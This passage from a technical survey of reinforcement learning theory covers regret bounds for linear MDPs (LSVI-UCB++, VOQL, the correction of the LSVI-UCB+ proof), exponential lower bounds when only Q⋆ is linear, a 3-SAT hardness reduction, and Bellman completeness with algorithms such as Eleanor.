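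The two bounds differ by a factor of √(dH), or about 45 for d = 100 and H = 20. The number of episodes needed for a given average loss grows with the square of the bound, so an algorithm that matched the lower bound would need about 2,000 times fewer episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Several algorithms now match the lower bound for large enough K. They remove the √H by weighting the regression by estimated variance and using a smaller bonus. They remove the √d by treating the optimal value function separately, which requires variance estimates that remain valid in later episodes. One of the algorithms keeps them valid by never letting a value estimate increase, and it updates the value estimates only rarely to keep the class of possible value functions small.

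### Noise that cannot be large at every step

LSVI-UCB uses a Hoeffding-type bonus, which depends only on the range of the noise. The value of the next state lies between 0 and H, so the bonus allows for noise of size H at every step. But the noise cannot be that large throughout an episode. Suppose a coin toss at the first step decides whether all later rewards are 1 or 0. The first transition then has a variance of about H²/4, and the later ones have zero variance because the toss has already determined the rewards.

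If rewards are deterministic and the policy is fixed, the variances of the next state's value over an episode add up, on average, to the variance of the total reward, which is at most H²/4. For H = 20, that is at most 100 in total, or an average of 5 per step, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.2. A single value between 0 and 20 can have a standard deviation of 10, which is √H times as large.

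A Bernstein-type bonus depends mainly on the variance. He, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, combine it with weighted ridge regression in an algorithm called LSVI-UCB++. At each step h it minimizes

Σ (wᵀφ_h^i − V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i))² / σ_i² + λ‖w‖²,

where σ_i² is an upper estimate of the variance of the i-th target. The reward does not appear in the target because the algorithm assumes that the learner knows it. The variance of V is E[V²] − (E[V])², and in a linear MDP both expectations are linear in φ, so the algorithm estimates the first by another regression with V² as the target. It then adds an allowance for estimation error and keeps σ_i² at H or above. (The pseudocode applies this minimum to σ_i, which would cancel the gain. Zhang and colleagues restate it for σ_i².) For H = 20, a transition with an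 estimated variance of 100 gets a weight of 1/100, and one with an almost certain outcome gets at most 1/20.

Division by σ_i scales the noise to a variance of at most 1. A rare outcome could still be very large on this scale, so the algorithm also raises σ_i for uncertain actions. The radius β of the ellipsoid can then be of order √d, where a Hoeffding-type bound for a fixed value function would give H√d. If u is the uncertainty √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), with the same weights in Λ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of all bonuses βu by

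β · √(Σσ²) · √(Σu²/σ²) ≈ √d · √(H²K) · √(dH) = d√(H³K) = dH√T.

### Separating out the optimal value function

This calculation omits the extra factor of √d in LSVI-UCB's regret bound, which arises because the algorithm's value functions depend on the data. The newer algorithms avoid this factor by writing the estimate as V = V⋆ + (V − V⋆). The optimal value function V⋆ is unknown but fixed, so the concentration bound for a single function applies to it. Bounding the remainder V − V⋆ still requires a covering argument because it depends on the data, but the remainder shrinks as the estimate improves. After enough episodes, the V⋆ term dominates. Azar, Osband and Munos used the same decomposition for finite tables in 2017.

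Choosing σ_i requires a bound on the remainder, so the algorithm also computes a pessimistic value function, which subtracts a bonus where the optimistic one adds it. With high probability V⋆ lies between the two, so their difference bounds the remainder. LSVI-UCB++ multiplies this difference by 4d³H² before adding it to σ_i², which more than offsets the looseness introduced by the covering argument.

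Another difficulty is that σ_i is fixed in episode i, while V keeps changing. If V later rose in some states, the remainder could have a larger variance than σ_i allows for, and the Bernstein inequality would no longer apply. LSVI-UCB++ prevents this by taking the minimum of each new optimistic estimate and the previous one. But if it did so in every episode, V would be a minimum of K functions, and the logarithm of the covering number would grow in proportion to K.

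The algorithm therefore updates V only when the determinant of some Λ_h has doubled since the last update. This happens at most about dH log(KH²) times, or roughly 50,000 times in a billion episodes for d = 100 and H = 20. The larger function class then affects only the remainder. Once K exceeds d²H², rare updates also reduce the computing time from order d²AHK² to d⁴H³AK.

### The correction of the first proof

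Hu and colleagues were the first to announce the optimal rate, at a 2022 conference, for an algorithm called LSVI-UCB+. It already used the variance weights and treated V⋆ separately. To keep σ_i valid in later episodes, they built an over-optimistic value function that was supposed to lie above every later optimistic one.

Two groups independently found an error in the proof of this regret bound. He et al. trace it to the last inequality, which treats the expected values of the ordinary optimistic functions as if they could only fall. But the over-optimistic function only bounds these functions from above, so they can still rise. For example, if the over-optimistic value in some state is 5 and the optimistic value is 3, the optimistic value could later rise to 4. The variance estimates may then be too small, so the regret bound remains unproven.

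*VOQL* (Agarwal, Jin and Zhang, 2022) kept the over-optimistic function but fitted it by unweighted regression and let the agent follow it in some rounds. Its algorithm also covers nonlinear function classes that satisfy a completeness condition. The revised paper by Hu and colleagues opens with an erratum, replaces the over-optimistic function with the rarely updated minimum from LSVI-UCB++, and credits the other two papers with reaching the optimal rate first.

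### How many episodes the improvement takes

The 2,000-fold saving comes from comparing only the terms that grow with √K. The newer bounds also have a very large term that does not grow with K. The table gives both terms for rewards between 0 and 1 per step, again without constants and logarithms. The last column shows the number of episodes after which each theorem guarantees an average loss of at most 0.1 out of a possible 20.

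| Algorithm | Growing term | Fixed term | Episodes for d = 100, H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | √(d³H⁴K) | none of comparable size | 2 × 10¹³ |
| LSVI-UCB++ | d√(H³K) | d⁷H⁸ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| VOQL | d√(H³K) | d⁶H⁶ | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| LSVI-UCB+, revised | d√(H³K) | d⁹H⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ |

Without the fixed term, the bounds for the three newer algorithms would require 8 × 10⁹ episodes. With it, the oldest theorem, for LSVI-UCB, gives by far the best guarantee at this accuracy. VOQL has the smallest fixed term of the three, and its bound is better than LSVI-UCB's only at average losses below about 3 × 10⁻⁹. The optimal rate therefore improves the guarantee only when K is very large. The bounds do not show that the newer algorithms need fewer samples at any realistic scale, although they may, since the fixed terms could be an artefact of the proofs.

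Theorists have largely overcome this problem for finite tables. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that many earlier optimality results also held only for enormous samples. They present algorithms that estimate the transition probabilities and are optimal even with little data.

The lower bound for linear MDPs is a worst case over all feature maps, and tabular MDPs can be learned faster. With one feature per state–action pair, d = SA, so the optimal linear rate corresponds to about (SA)²H³/ε² episodes, while the best tabular algorithms need only about SAH³/ε².

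### When the best action leads by a fixed gap

The bandit argument also shows why regret can grow only logarithmically in K if every suboptimal action falls short of the best one by at least Δ. As before, the loss r in a round is at most 2βw, where w is the uncertainty of the chosen action. Since r is also either zero or at least Δ, r ≤ r²/Δ ≤ 4β²w²/Δ. The squares w² sum to about d log K, so the total regret is of order β²d log K/Δ.

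*Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2020) proved the first such result for linear MDPs, the bound of order d³H⁵/Δ for LSVI-UCB quoted in the previous section. It also showed that for small enough gaps, every algorithm has regret of order at least dH/Δ on some linear MDP. The two bounds differ by a factor of d²H⁴, which is 1.6 billion for d = 100 and H = 20.

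In 2026, Zhang and colleagues narrowed this gap to a factor of d, up to logarithms. They proved that a slightly modified LSVI-UCB++ has expected regret Õ(d²H³/Δ + d⁶H⁵) and raised the lower bound for all algorithms to dH³ log K/Δ. The factor H³ and the growth with log K are therefore unavoidable.

They also investigated whether optimism itself causes the remaining factor of d. They proved a lower bound of d²H³/Δ for a class of algorithms, including LSVI-UCB++, whose ellipsoidal bonus stays active throughout learning. A sharper analysis of LSVI-UCB++ therefore cannot remove the factor. Only an algorithm that explores differently could avoid it, and whether one exists is an open question.

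The fixed term is again large. The new bound improves on the 2020 bound for LSVI-UCB only if Δ is below about 1/d³, or one in a million for d = 100. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, however, LSVI-UCB++ had lower regret than the baselines, and its regret grew roughly logarithmically. The theorem assumes known features, known deterministic rewards and a positive Δ.

### Losses that change between episodes

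All of these algorithms reuse old data, assuming that the reward function stays the same. In an adversarial linear MDP, the transitions are fixed, but an adversary picks new loss weights θ_{k,h} for every episode k and step h. Regret is measured against the best single policy in hindsight. From 2021 on, successive efficient algorithms lowered the regret from order K^{14/15} to K^{3/4}, and a 2024 algorithm reached √K but took exponential time.

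*A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zhou, October 2026) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm with √K regret. Its regret is Õ(d⁵H^{9/2}√K). The learner knows the features but not the transitions. It observes the states it visits and, at the end of each episode, the total loss, but not the loss of each step. The adversary must fix all losses before learning begins.

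The algorithm treats the whole problem as a linear bandit. Every policy has a vector of dH numbers, its expected features at each step, and its expected loss is linear in this vector. The difficulty is that the learner does not know which vectors are achievable, because that depends on the transitions. The algorithm therefore starts with a set that is too large and repeats three steps:

1. It picks 2dH test points in the set, spread around an average that favours vectors with low estimated loss.
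2. For each point, it looks for a mixture of policies whose expected features come close. If the data show that no policy can achieve the point, it cuts off that part of the set and returns to step 1.
3. Once it has a mixture for every point, it draws one of the policies at random, plays it for an episode, and updates the loss estimate from the total.

The rate is optimal in K, but not in d or H. For d = H = 10, the bound falls below the largest possible loss, HK, only after about 10¹⁷ episodes.

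### Fewer calls to regression and planning

LSVI-UCB solves H regressions in every episode, which is impractical if each fit means training a large model. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency*, Hu, Qian and Simchi-Levi (2026) measure computation by the number of calls to an offline regression routine, which fits a model to a batch of independent episodes, and a planning routine, which finds the best policy mixture for a given model and exploration term. Their algorithm fixes a mixture, plays it for a long stretch, and then fits a model. It needs on the order of H log log K calls to each routine if it knows the number of episodes K in advance, and H log K otherwise. With H = 10 and 10¹³ episodes, their schedule has five phases, which means 50 regressions and 55 planning calls.

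The drawback is regret of order K^{3/4}, which the paper describes as suboptimal. With total reward per episode scaled to at most 1, reducing the average loss per episode to 0.01 takes about 10⁸ episodes at this rate and 10⁴ at the √K rate, ignoring all other factors. The call count also excludes the computation within each call, and the planning problem may be hard when there are infinitely many states.

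The algorithm assumes known features and a known class of models that contains the true one. It also makes the strong assumption that the square roots of the lengths of the vectors μ_h(s′), summed over all next states s′, total at most a constant c. If some action leads to a uniformly random state among a million, each of those vectors has length at least 10⁻⁶, so c is at least 1,000. The regret bound grows with the fifth power of c. The guarantee allows infinitely many states, but it is informative only when transitions concentrate on relatively few of them.

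## When only the optimal value function is linear

LSVI-UCB and its successors need linear transitions as well as linear rewards. But if Q⋆ is linear in φ and the learner knows its d weights, it can pick the best action in every state, however complicated the transitions are. This raises the question of whether a linear Q⋆ is also enough for learning.

In ordinary regression, a linear target is enough for efficient learning. If the labels equal θᵀφ plus noise, least squares on n examples predicts new examples from the same source with a squared error of about d/n. A one-step problem is almost as easy, since Q⋆ is just the reward. For longer horizons, the learner has no labels for Q⋆. A label for Q⋆(s, a) would be the total reward after taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards, which the learner cannot do yet. LSVI-UCB can use its own estimates instead only because the transitions are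 linear. Without linear transitions, the number of observations a learner needs can grow exponentially with d or H. Even when few observations suffice, processing them can be computationally intractable.

### Features that are almost right

In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) studied the case where Q⋆ is only approximately linear. Their example is a binary tree with H levels. The agent starts at the root and goes left or right at each step. One leaf has a reward of 1 and all the others have a reward of 0. The agent knows the whole tree except which leaf has the reward, so it can only try the leaves one by one. For H = 30, there are about 540 million leaves.

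On each level, Q⋆ is 1 for the one state that leads to the rewarded leaf and 0 for the rest. The features would need one dimension per leaf to represent this exactly for every possible choice of rewarded leaf. Far fewer dimensions are enough if we allow an error of δ, because a high-dimensional space contains many nearly perpendicular directions. In d dimensions, we can find about exp(dδ²/16) unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most δ in absolute value. If each state on a level has its own vector φ from this set, and θ is the vector of the state that leads to the rewarded leaf, then θᵀφ is 1 for that state and within δ of 0 for all others. With δ = 0.1, about 32,000 features are enough for the 540 million leaves.

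Du and colleagues prove that a learner may need on the order of

min{|S|, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16)}

trajectories to find a policy within 1/2 of the best with probability 0.9, where |S| is the number of states. This holds with only two actions, with known transitions, and even if every policy's Q is within δ of a linear function. The last term depends strongly on δ. For d = 12,288, the feature dimension of GPT-3, it is about 2,000 at δ = 0.1 and 2 × 10¹³ at δ = 0.2.

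Regression on randomly chosen leaves would be easy here, because predicting 0 everywhere is wrong for only one leaf in 540 million and the average error is negligible. But the agent needs to find that leaf, and the features do not help. Du and colleagues point out that random unit vectors work as features in the construction, so almost every feature map makes this tree hard. The result is weaker evidence about practice, because a reward hidden in a single leaf is an extreme case. Du and colleagues also suggest that assumptions about the reward could make a crucial difference.

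The theorem also shows that an approximation error of order √(H/d) in the value function can make it exponentially hard to find a policy within 1/2 of the best, so in the worst case the error is magnified by about √(d/H). *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) describes a matching positive result. If every policy's Q is within ε of linear, a learner with a simulator can get within about √d·ε of the best policy with polynomially many queries, but getting within about ε can take exponentially many.

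Du and colleagues prove the same lower bound when each transition probability is within δ of linear. This is consistent with the guarantee of Jin and colleagues for nearly linear MDPs, which assumes a limit on the total error over all next states. With millions of next states, tiny errors in each probability can add up to a completely different distribution.

Suppose the best action follows a linear rule, so that in every state a linear function scores it above every other action by a fixed margin. Du and colleagues show that a learner may still need on the order of min{2^H, 2^d} trajectories, again with two actions and known transitions. If the learner can watch an expert, polynomially many demonstrations are enough, because the expert's choices show which actions are best.

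### One hidden direction

Such an example is harder to build when Q⋆ is exactly linear, because the linear function must satisfy the Bellman equation at every step. Weisz and colleagues found the first. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) gives a simpler one, in which the best action's value also exceeds every other action's by at least a constant.

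Take m unit vectors v₁, …, v_m in d dimensions whose inner products with each other lie between −1/6 and 1/6. There are m actions and m ordinary states, and state i and action i share the vector vᵢ. There is also a final state in which the agent can earn nothing more. One action, a⋆, is secret. Write p(i, j) = vᵢᵀvⱼ + 1/3, which lies between 1/6 and 1/2 for different i and j. In state i, at every step before the last,

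- action i pays 1/8 and leads to the final state,
- action a⋆, if it differs from i, pays p(i, a⋆) and leads to the final state,
- any other action j costs p(i, j)/3, then leads to state j with probability p(i, j) and otherwise to the final state.

Playing a⋆ immediately is always best. From a state j other than a⋆, it gives V⋆(j) = p(j, a⋆) = vⱼᵀv_{a⋆} + 1/3. The value of an ordinary action j in state i is therefore

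Q⋆(i, j) = −p(i, j)/3 + p(i, j)(vⱼᵀv_{a⋆} + 1/3) = p(i, j)·vⱼᵀv_{a⋆}.

The action's negative reward exactly cancels the 1/3 in the value of the next state, leaving a linear function of the feature vector p(i, j)vⱼ with weights v_{a⋆}. The same formula gives the right value for a⋆ because v_{a⋆} has length 1. One additional feature handles action i and the final state. None of the features depends on a⋆, so knowing them does not reveal a⋆.

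If the vectors were all exactly perpendicular, a⋆ would be worth 1/3, action i would be worth 1/8 and every other action 0. In general, a⋆ is worth at least 1/6 in any state but its own, and ordinary actions are worth at most 1/12. The best action is therefore always worth at least 1/24 more than any other.

Before the last step, ordinary actions have the same rewards and transition probabilities whichever action is secret, so an agent that tries a thousand of them rules out those thousand and learns nothing about the rest. At the last step there is no future value, so the reward must equal Q⋆, and the reward of an ordinary action reveals vⱼᵀv_{a⋆}. But the agent gets there only if it survives H − 1 transitions, each with probability at most 1/2. For H = 30, that happens less than once in 500 million episodes. To identify a⋆, the agent has to guess it or reach the last step, and Wang and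 colleagues conclude that finding a policy within 0.05 of the best takes 2^{Ω(min{d, H})} episodes, where the exponent is at least a constant multiple of min{d, H}.

The problem would be easy if the learner were given values of Q⋆ as labels. Each value for an ordinary action is a linear equation in the d unknown coordinates of v_{a⋆}, so about d independent values determine it. A simulator provides these values because the learner can query last-step rewards without having to survive until the last step. Polynomially many simulator queries are enough for any problem with linear Q⋆ and a constant gap. Wang and colleagues therefore describe a simulator as exponentially more powerful than ordinary interaction in this setting. For tabular problems, by contrast, the known bounds with and without a simulator are nearly the same.

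Wang and colleagues modify the example so that some policy reaches every state with certainty. This answers the objection that the example depends on states the agent can hardly ever reach. In the modified version, a⋆ leads to a special state from which all others are reachable, but the agent still has to find a⋆ first.

They also give two conditions, either of which makes polynomially many episodes sufficient for any number of actions when Q⋆ is linear and there is a gap. One of them, hypercontractivity, bounds the fourth moment of every linear function of the features by a constant C times the square of its second moment, under every policy. The hard example violates this condition because under some policies the features at step H are zero unless the agent has survived, which forces C to be at least 2^{H−1}. The other condition similarly prevents a policy's shortfall from being concentrated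 in rare states.

### Hiding the direction from a simulator

Weisz and colleagues had to make the last step uninformative even for a learner that can query it directly. Their process is a tree in which a⋆ is again the best action in every state and immediately leaves the tree. At the root, its value exceeds that of every other action by at least 1/4. This gap shrinks by a constant factor at each level and is exponentially small at the bottom. There, every other action gives reward 1 with a tiny probability and otherwise 0, so a learner sees only zeros unless it makes a huge number of queries. This gives a lower bound of min(e^{Ω(d)}, Ω(2^H)) queries. Since a simulator only makes learning easier, the bound also holds for a learner that must play whole episodes.

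All transitions in this tree are deterministic, and only the last rewards are random. This randomness is essential to the tree's difficulty. Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that if rewards and transitions are deterministic and Q⋆ is linear, a learner acts suboptimally in at most d episodes, or dH steps, however many episodes it plays. Without noise in the rewards, a learner in the tree could detect an exponentially small inner product as easily as a large one.

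| Result | What holds exactly or approximately | Access | Actions | Samples needed, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Every policy's Q is within δ of linear | Known transitions | 2 | min{\|S\|, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16)} |
| Weisz and colleagues | Q⋆ is linear | Simulator | about e^{d/128} | min(e^{Ω(d)}, 2^H) |
| Wang and colleagues | Q⋆ is linear, gap of 1/24 | Episodes only | about e^{d/288} | 2^{Ω(min{d, H})} |

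The constants in the exponents make the results in the last two rows weak unless d is large. For d = 1,000, the formula e^{d/288} guarantees only 32 nearly perpendicular vectors, although the space has 1,000 exactly perpendicular axes. For d = 5,000, it guarantees 35 million. The theorems rule out any polynomial guarantee based on a linear Q⋆ alone, but they have little bearing on problems with a few dozen features.

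Both exact constructions also use exponentially many actions. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) summarize earlier work on how the number of actions affects the number of samples needed. If only Q⋆ or only V⋆ is linear, polynomially many samples are enough for a constant number of actions, but exponential lower bounds appear once there are more actions than features. If both are linear, polynomially many samples are enough for any number of actions. However, the known algorithms for these cases all take time exponential in d or H.

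### From a logic formula to a decision process

Kane and colleagues proved that, unless NP = RP, no randomized algorithm can find a policy within 1/4 of the best in time polynomial in d, even if transitions are deterministic, there are only two actions, and Q⋆ and V⋆ are both linear. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be checked quickly. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time, with no false "yes" and only a limited chance of a false "no". Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ.

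The proof turns the 3-SAT problem into a decision process. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to its v variables satisfies every clause. A 1985 result by Valiant and Vazirani lets Kane and colleagues consider only formulas with at most one solution, which we call w⋆ if it exists.

Each state represents an assignment w and the number l of moves made so far. The first state sets every variable to false. If w violates some clause, the agent has three actions, each of which flips one variable of the first violated clause. The solution satisfies this clause and w does not, so they disagree on at least one of its variables. At least one of the three flips therefore brings w closer to the solution, and the right sequence of flips reaches the solution from any state in at most v moves.

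The agent receives a reward only when it reaches the solution or when it runs out of moves after H steps. The reward is 1 with probability

g(l, w) = (1 − (l + dist(w, w⋆))/(H + v))^r

and otherwise 0, where dist counts the variables on which w and w⋆ differ, and r is a parameter of the construction. A correct flip raises l by one and lowers the distance by one, so g stays the same. A wrong flip raises both. The optimal value V⋆ of a state is therefore exactly g(l, w).

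Suppose there are three variables, the only solution is (true, true, false), r = 2 and H = 9. The first state is at distance 2 from it, so its value is (1 − 2/12)² = 0.69. If the agent flips x₁ or x₂, the value stays at 0.69. If it flips x₃, the distance rises to 3 after one move and the value drops to (1 − 4/12)² = 0.44.

These values are linear in features that one can compute without knowing the solution. If we write true as 1 and false as −1, the distance equals (v − wᵀw⋆)/2, which is linear in w⋆. The value is thus a polynomial of degree r in the coordinates of w⋆. The unknown weights are the products of up to r of these coordinates, and the features are their coefficients, which depend only on w and l. There are at most 2v^r features. Transitions are deterministic, so each action can use the features of the state it leads to, which makes Q⋆ linear as well.

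A fast learning algorithm would now solve 3-SAT. The solver runs the learner on this process and computes the transitions and features from the formula. The rewards at the last step depend on w⋆, so the solver cannot compute them and always reports 0 there. Kane and colleagues set H = v^r, which makes a nonzero reward at the last step so unlikely that the learner would almost certainly never see one. For v = 100 and r = 8, the probability is at most 10⁻¹¹², while the number of features is only about 2 × 10¹⁶. Raising r makes the reward rarer much faster than it adds features. Reaching the solution, by contrast, gives a reward with probability at least 1/2, so any policy within 1/4 of the best has to reach it. The solver checks whether the policy ends at a satisfying assignment and answers accordingly. A learner that runs in time d^q thus yields a solver that runs in time of order v^{8q+16q²},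 which is polynomial in v for any fixed q.

To use only two actions, Kane and colleagues split each choice among three flips into two successive choices. This increases the number of features at most quadratically.

The obstacle for the learner in this process is computation, not data. It could keep a list of the clauses it has met, compute an assignment that satisfies all of them, and walk towards that assignment. Whenever a listed clause is violated, flipping one of its variables brings the learner closer, so within v moves it either reaches the assignment or meets a new clause. There are only O(v) clauses, so O(v²) moves are enough to find the solution. But computing an assignment that satisfies the listed clauses is again a 3-SAT problem.

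The reduction also depends on random rewards. If the last step gave a reward of exactly g(l, w), that one reward would reveal the distance to the solution, and about v independent distances would determine w⋆. Learning would then be easy, but the solver could not simulate the process because it cannot compute those distances. This agrees with Wen and Van Roy's result, and Kane and colleagues list deterministic rewards among the few assumptions known to permit computationally efficient learning.

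### The refuted hypothesis

If NP ≠ RP, no learner can run in polynomial time, but this does not determine how much longer a learner must take. To bound the time more precisely, Kane and colleagues assumed the Randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which, for some constant c > 0, no randomized algorithm can solve 3-SAT with v variables in time 2^{cv}, even if it may err with probability 1/2. They proved that under this hypothesis a learner needs more than d^{O(log d/log log d)} time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

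A follow-up, *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023), strengthened this to an exponential bound under the same hypothesis. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) gives the bound as exp(Õ(min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/4}))).

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of the number of variables n, with a proof formalized in Lean. The algorithm is deterministic, so it also refutes the randomized version of the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^{O(n log log n/√(log n))}, times a polynomial in the size of the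 formula.

The hypothesis therefore no longer supports the two time bounds based on it. They may still be true, since, as Fortnow notes, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. The reductions also remain valid, so a learner that beat the bound of Kane and colleagues would solve 3-SAT formulas with v variables and at most one solution in time 2^{O(v/log v)}, which is faster than OpenAI's algorithm. The bound would thus follow from the weaker hypothesis that no algorithm for such formulas is that fast. Something similar probably holds for the 2023 bound. Its exponent suggests that the reduction turns v variables into about v⁴ features. If so, a learner that took time exp(d^{0.2}) would solve 3-SAT in roughly exp(v^{0.8}), also far faster than the new algorithm.

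The refutation doesn't supply a fast learning algorithm either. The reduction uses a learner to solve 3-SAT, and turning a fast 3-SAT algorithm into a fast learner would need a reduction in the other direction. Kane and colleagues describe their learning problem as one in NP, so in principle it could be translated into 3-SAT. But Fortnow warns that such translations can add too many variables for the new algorithm to help, as they do for the travelling salesman problem. The algorithm also has no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's version is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

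The theorem that rules out polynomial time unless NP = RP is unaffected, because 2^{o(n)} can be far larger than any polynomial. Its assumption that NP ≠ RP is unproved. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which was still an open problem on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). The sample bounds of Du, Weisz, Wang and their colleagues need no such assumption, because they hold even for a learner with unlimited computing time.

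## Assumptions between linear optimal values and linear MDPs

Assuming only that Q⋆ is linear is not enough for efficient learning, while assuming a linear MDP excludes the linear-quadratic problem. Theorists have concentrated on two assumptions between these in strength.

Bellman completeness is about value iteration. For every weight vector w at step h + 1, there must be a weight vector w′ at step h such that, for all states and actions,

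φ_h(s, a)ᵀw′ = r_h(s, a) + E[max_{a′} φ_{h+1}(s′, a′)ᵀw].

The regression in value iteration then has a linear target whenever the next step's estimate is linear. The other assumption, linear Qπ, requires Q^π(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀw^π for every policy π, with different weights for each. This suits policy iteration, which alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and improving the policy.

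Each assumption implies that Q⋆ is linear, and a linear MDP satisfies both. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues proved in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) that neither assumption implies the other, so both are strictly weaker than assuming a linear MDP. The linear-quadratic problem also satisfies completeness, as Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo note in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026).

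### Two small processes

The following two-step process is complete but does not have linear Qπ. It is adapted from Golowich and Moitra (2024), *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*. The agent first moves left or right. Neither move gives a reward, and both have a single feature, equal to 1. Left leads to state X, and right leads to Y or Z with equal probability. Each of these three states has two actions, and each action's reward equals its feature.

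| State | Features of the two actions | Best value if the weight is w |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 and −1 | \|w\| |
| Y | 2 and 0 | max(2w, 0) |
| Z | −2 and 0 | max(−2w, 0) |

Going left is worth |w|. Going right is worth the average of the last two rows, which is also |w|. A first-step weight of |w| therefore fits both moves for every w, so the process is complete. But under the policy that takes the action with feature −1 in X, 2 in Y and 0 in Z, left is worth −1 and right is worth 1. The two moves have the same feature, so no linear function can assign them these different values.

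Adding a feature can break completeness. Suppose we give the second step another feature, equal to 1 in X and 0 elsewhere. Completeness must now cover this feature too, since it is itself a linear function. One step of value iteration turns it into 1 for left and 0 for right, which the first step's features cannot represent. Completeness therefore fails, even though Q⋆ is still linear. Linear Qπ does not have this problem, because the old weights still work if the new feature gets weight 0. Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration*, consider this a major drawback of completeness, since selecting the right features could be intractable for networks with billions of parameters.

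*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2025, revised 2026) gives an example where Qπ is linear but completeness fails. In the starting state, moving up gives a reward of 1 and nothing afterwards. Moving down gives 0.5 and leads to a state where every action gives another 0.5. Both moves are worth 1 under every policy, so a single feature is enough, equal to 1 for the two moves, 0.5 in the state below and 0 elsewhere. But if value iteration starts from a weight w at the second step, it gives 1 for up and 0.5 + 0.5w for down. Because the two moves have the same feature, completeness requires these values to agree for every w, but they agree only at w = 1, the weight that gives the true values of policies.

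### Why the bonus fails

The proof for LSVI-UCB does not carry over to complete processes because the bonus and the cap make the algorithm's value estimates nonlinear.

In the process with X, Y and Z, suppose the estimated second-step weight is 0. There is only one feature, so the bonus is proportional to the feature's absolute value, and the largest bonus is some number b in X and 2b in Y and Z. The regression target at the first step is therefore b for left and 2b for right. Because both moves have the same feature, the regression gives them the same value. With b fixed, more first-step data cannot correct the underestimate for right. Zanette and colleagues warn that such errors can grow exponentially over a long horizon.

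The cap alone can cause the same problem. Golowich and Moitra describe a complete process in which two moves have features 1 and 2 and lead to states whose best values, for a weight of 1, are H and 2H. These values are linear in the features. Capping them at H makes both equal to H, and no single weight on the features can produce that.

### Optimising over all weights at once

Zanette and colleagues keep the estimate linear by building optimism into the choice of weights. Their algorithm, Eleanor, chooses the weight vectors for all H steps in a single optimisation problem. The weights at step h must lie in an ellipsoid around the ridge regression estimate, whose targets use the weights chosen for step h + 1. Among all combinations that satisfy these constraints, Eleanor picks the one with the highest value in the starting state and follows its greedy policy for an episode.

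Suppose that in the process with X, Y and Z, the data are consistent with second-step weights between −0.5 and 1.5. LSVI-UCB in effect chooses the most favourable weight separately for each action, 1.5 if the feature is positive and −0.5 if it is negative. Eleanor must use one weight for all actions and chooses 1.5, so it estimates the value of both first moves as 1.5. It estimates the value of the action with feature −1 in X as −1.5, although the true value could be as high as 0.5. Eleanor's estimate is therefore optimistic at the starting state but not at every later one, and Zanette and colleagues show that this is enough.

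With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, its regret is Õ(dH²√K), a factor of √d lower than LSVI-UCB's, because its value functions do not include the bonus and its d × d matrix. For d = H = 10, the bound implies about 10⁸ episodes to find a policy within 0.1 of the best, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

Eleanor also works when the process is only nearly complete. The inherent Bellman error I is the largest error that remains when the result of one step of value iteration from a linear function is fitted with the best linear function. If values are at most 1, this error adds about H√d·I to the loss per episode, which is about a third of the range of values when I = 0.01 and d = H = 10. Zanette and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in general. Eleanor must be given I in advance.

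The difficulty is computational, because the regression estimate at each step depends on the next step's weights through a maximum over actions, which makes the problem nonconvex. Golowich and Moitra think an efficient method is unlikely to exist, so later work has looked for a different way to explore.

### Efficient algorithms under completeness

The first polynomial-time algorithm for complete processes was Francis, which Zanette and colleagues also published in 2020. It builds a policy cover, a small set of policies that together explore the feature space as thoroughly as possible. Golowich and Moitra point out a limitation: the algorithm needs reachability, meaning that for every direction in feature space, some policy must reach it. Theorists avoid such a condition in other settings by analysing a truncated process without the hard-to-reach states, but here truncation breaks completeness.

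Golowich and Moitra returned to bonuses and looked for one whose expectation stays linear. Completeness guarantees this for max_a wᵀφ(s, a) with any fixed w, and therefore also for an average over many w. Their basic bonus draws w from a normal distribution that is wide in poorly explored directions:

F(s) = E_w[max_a wᵀφ(s, a)].

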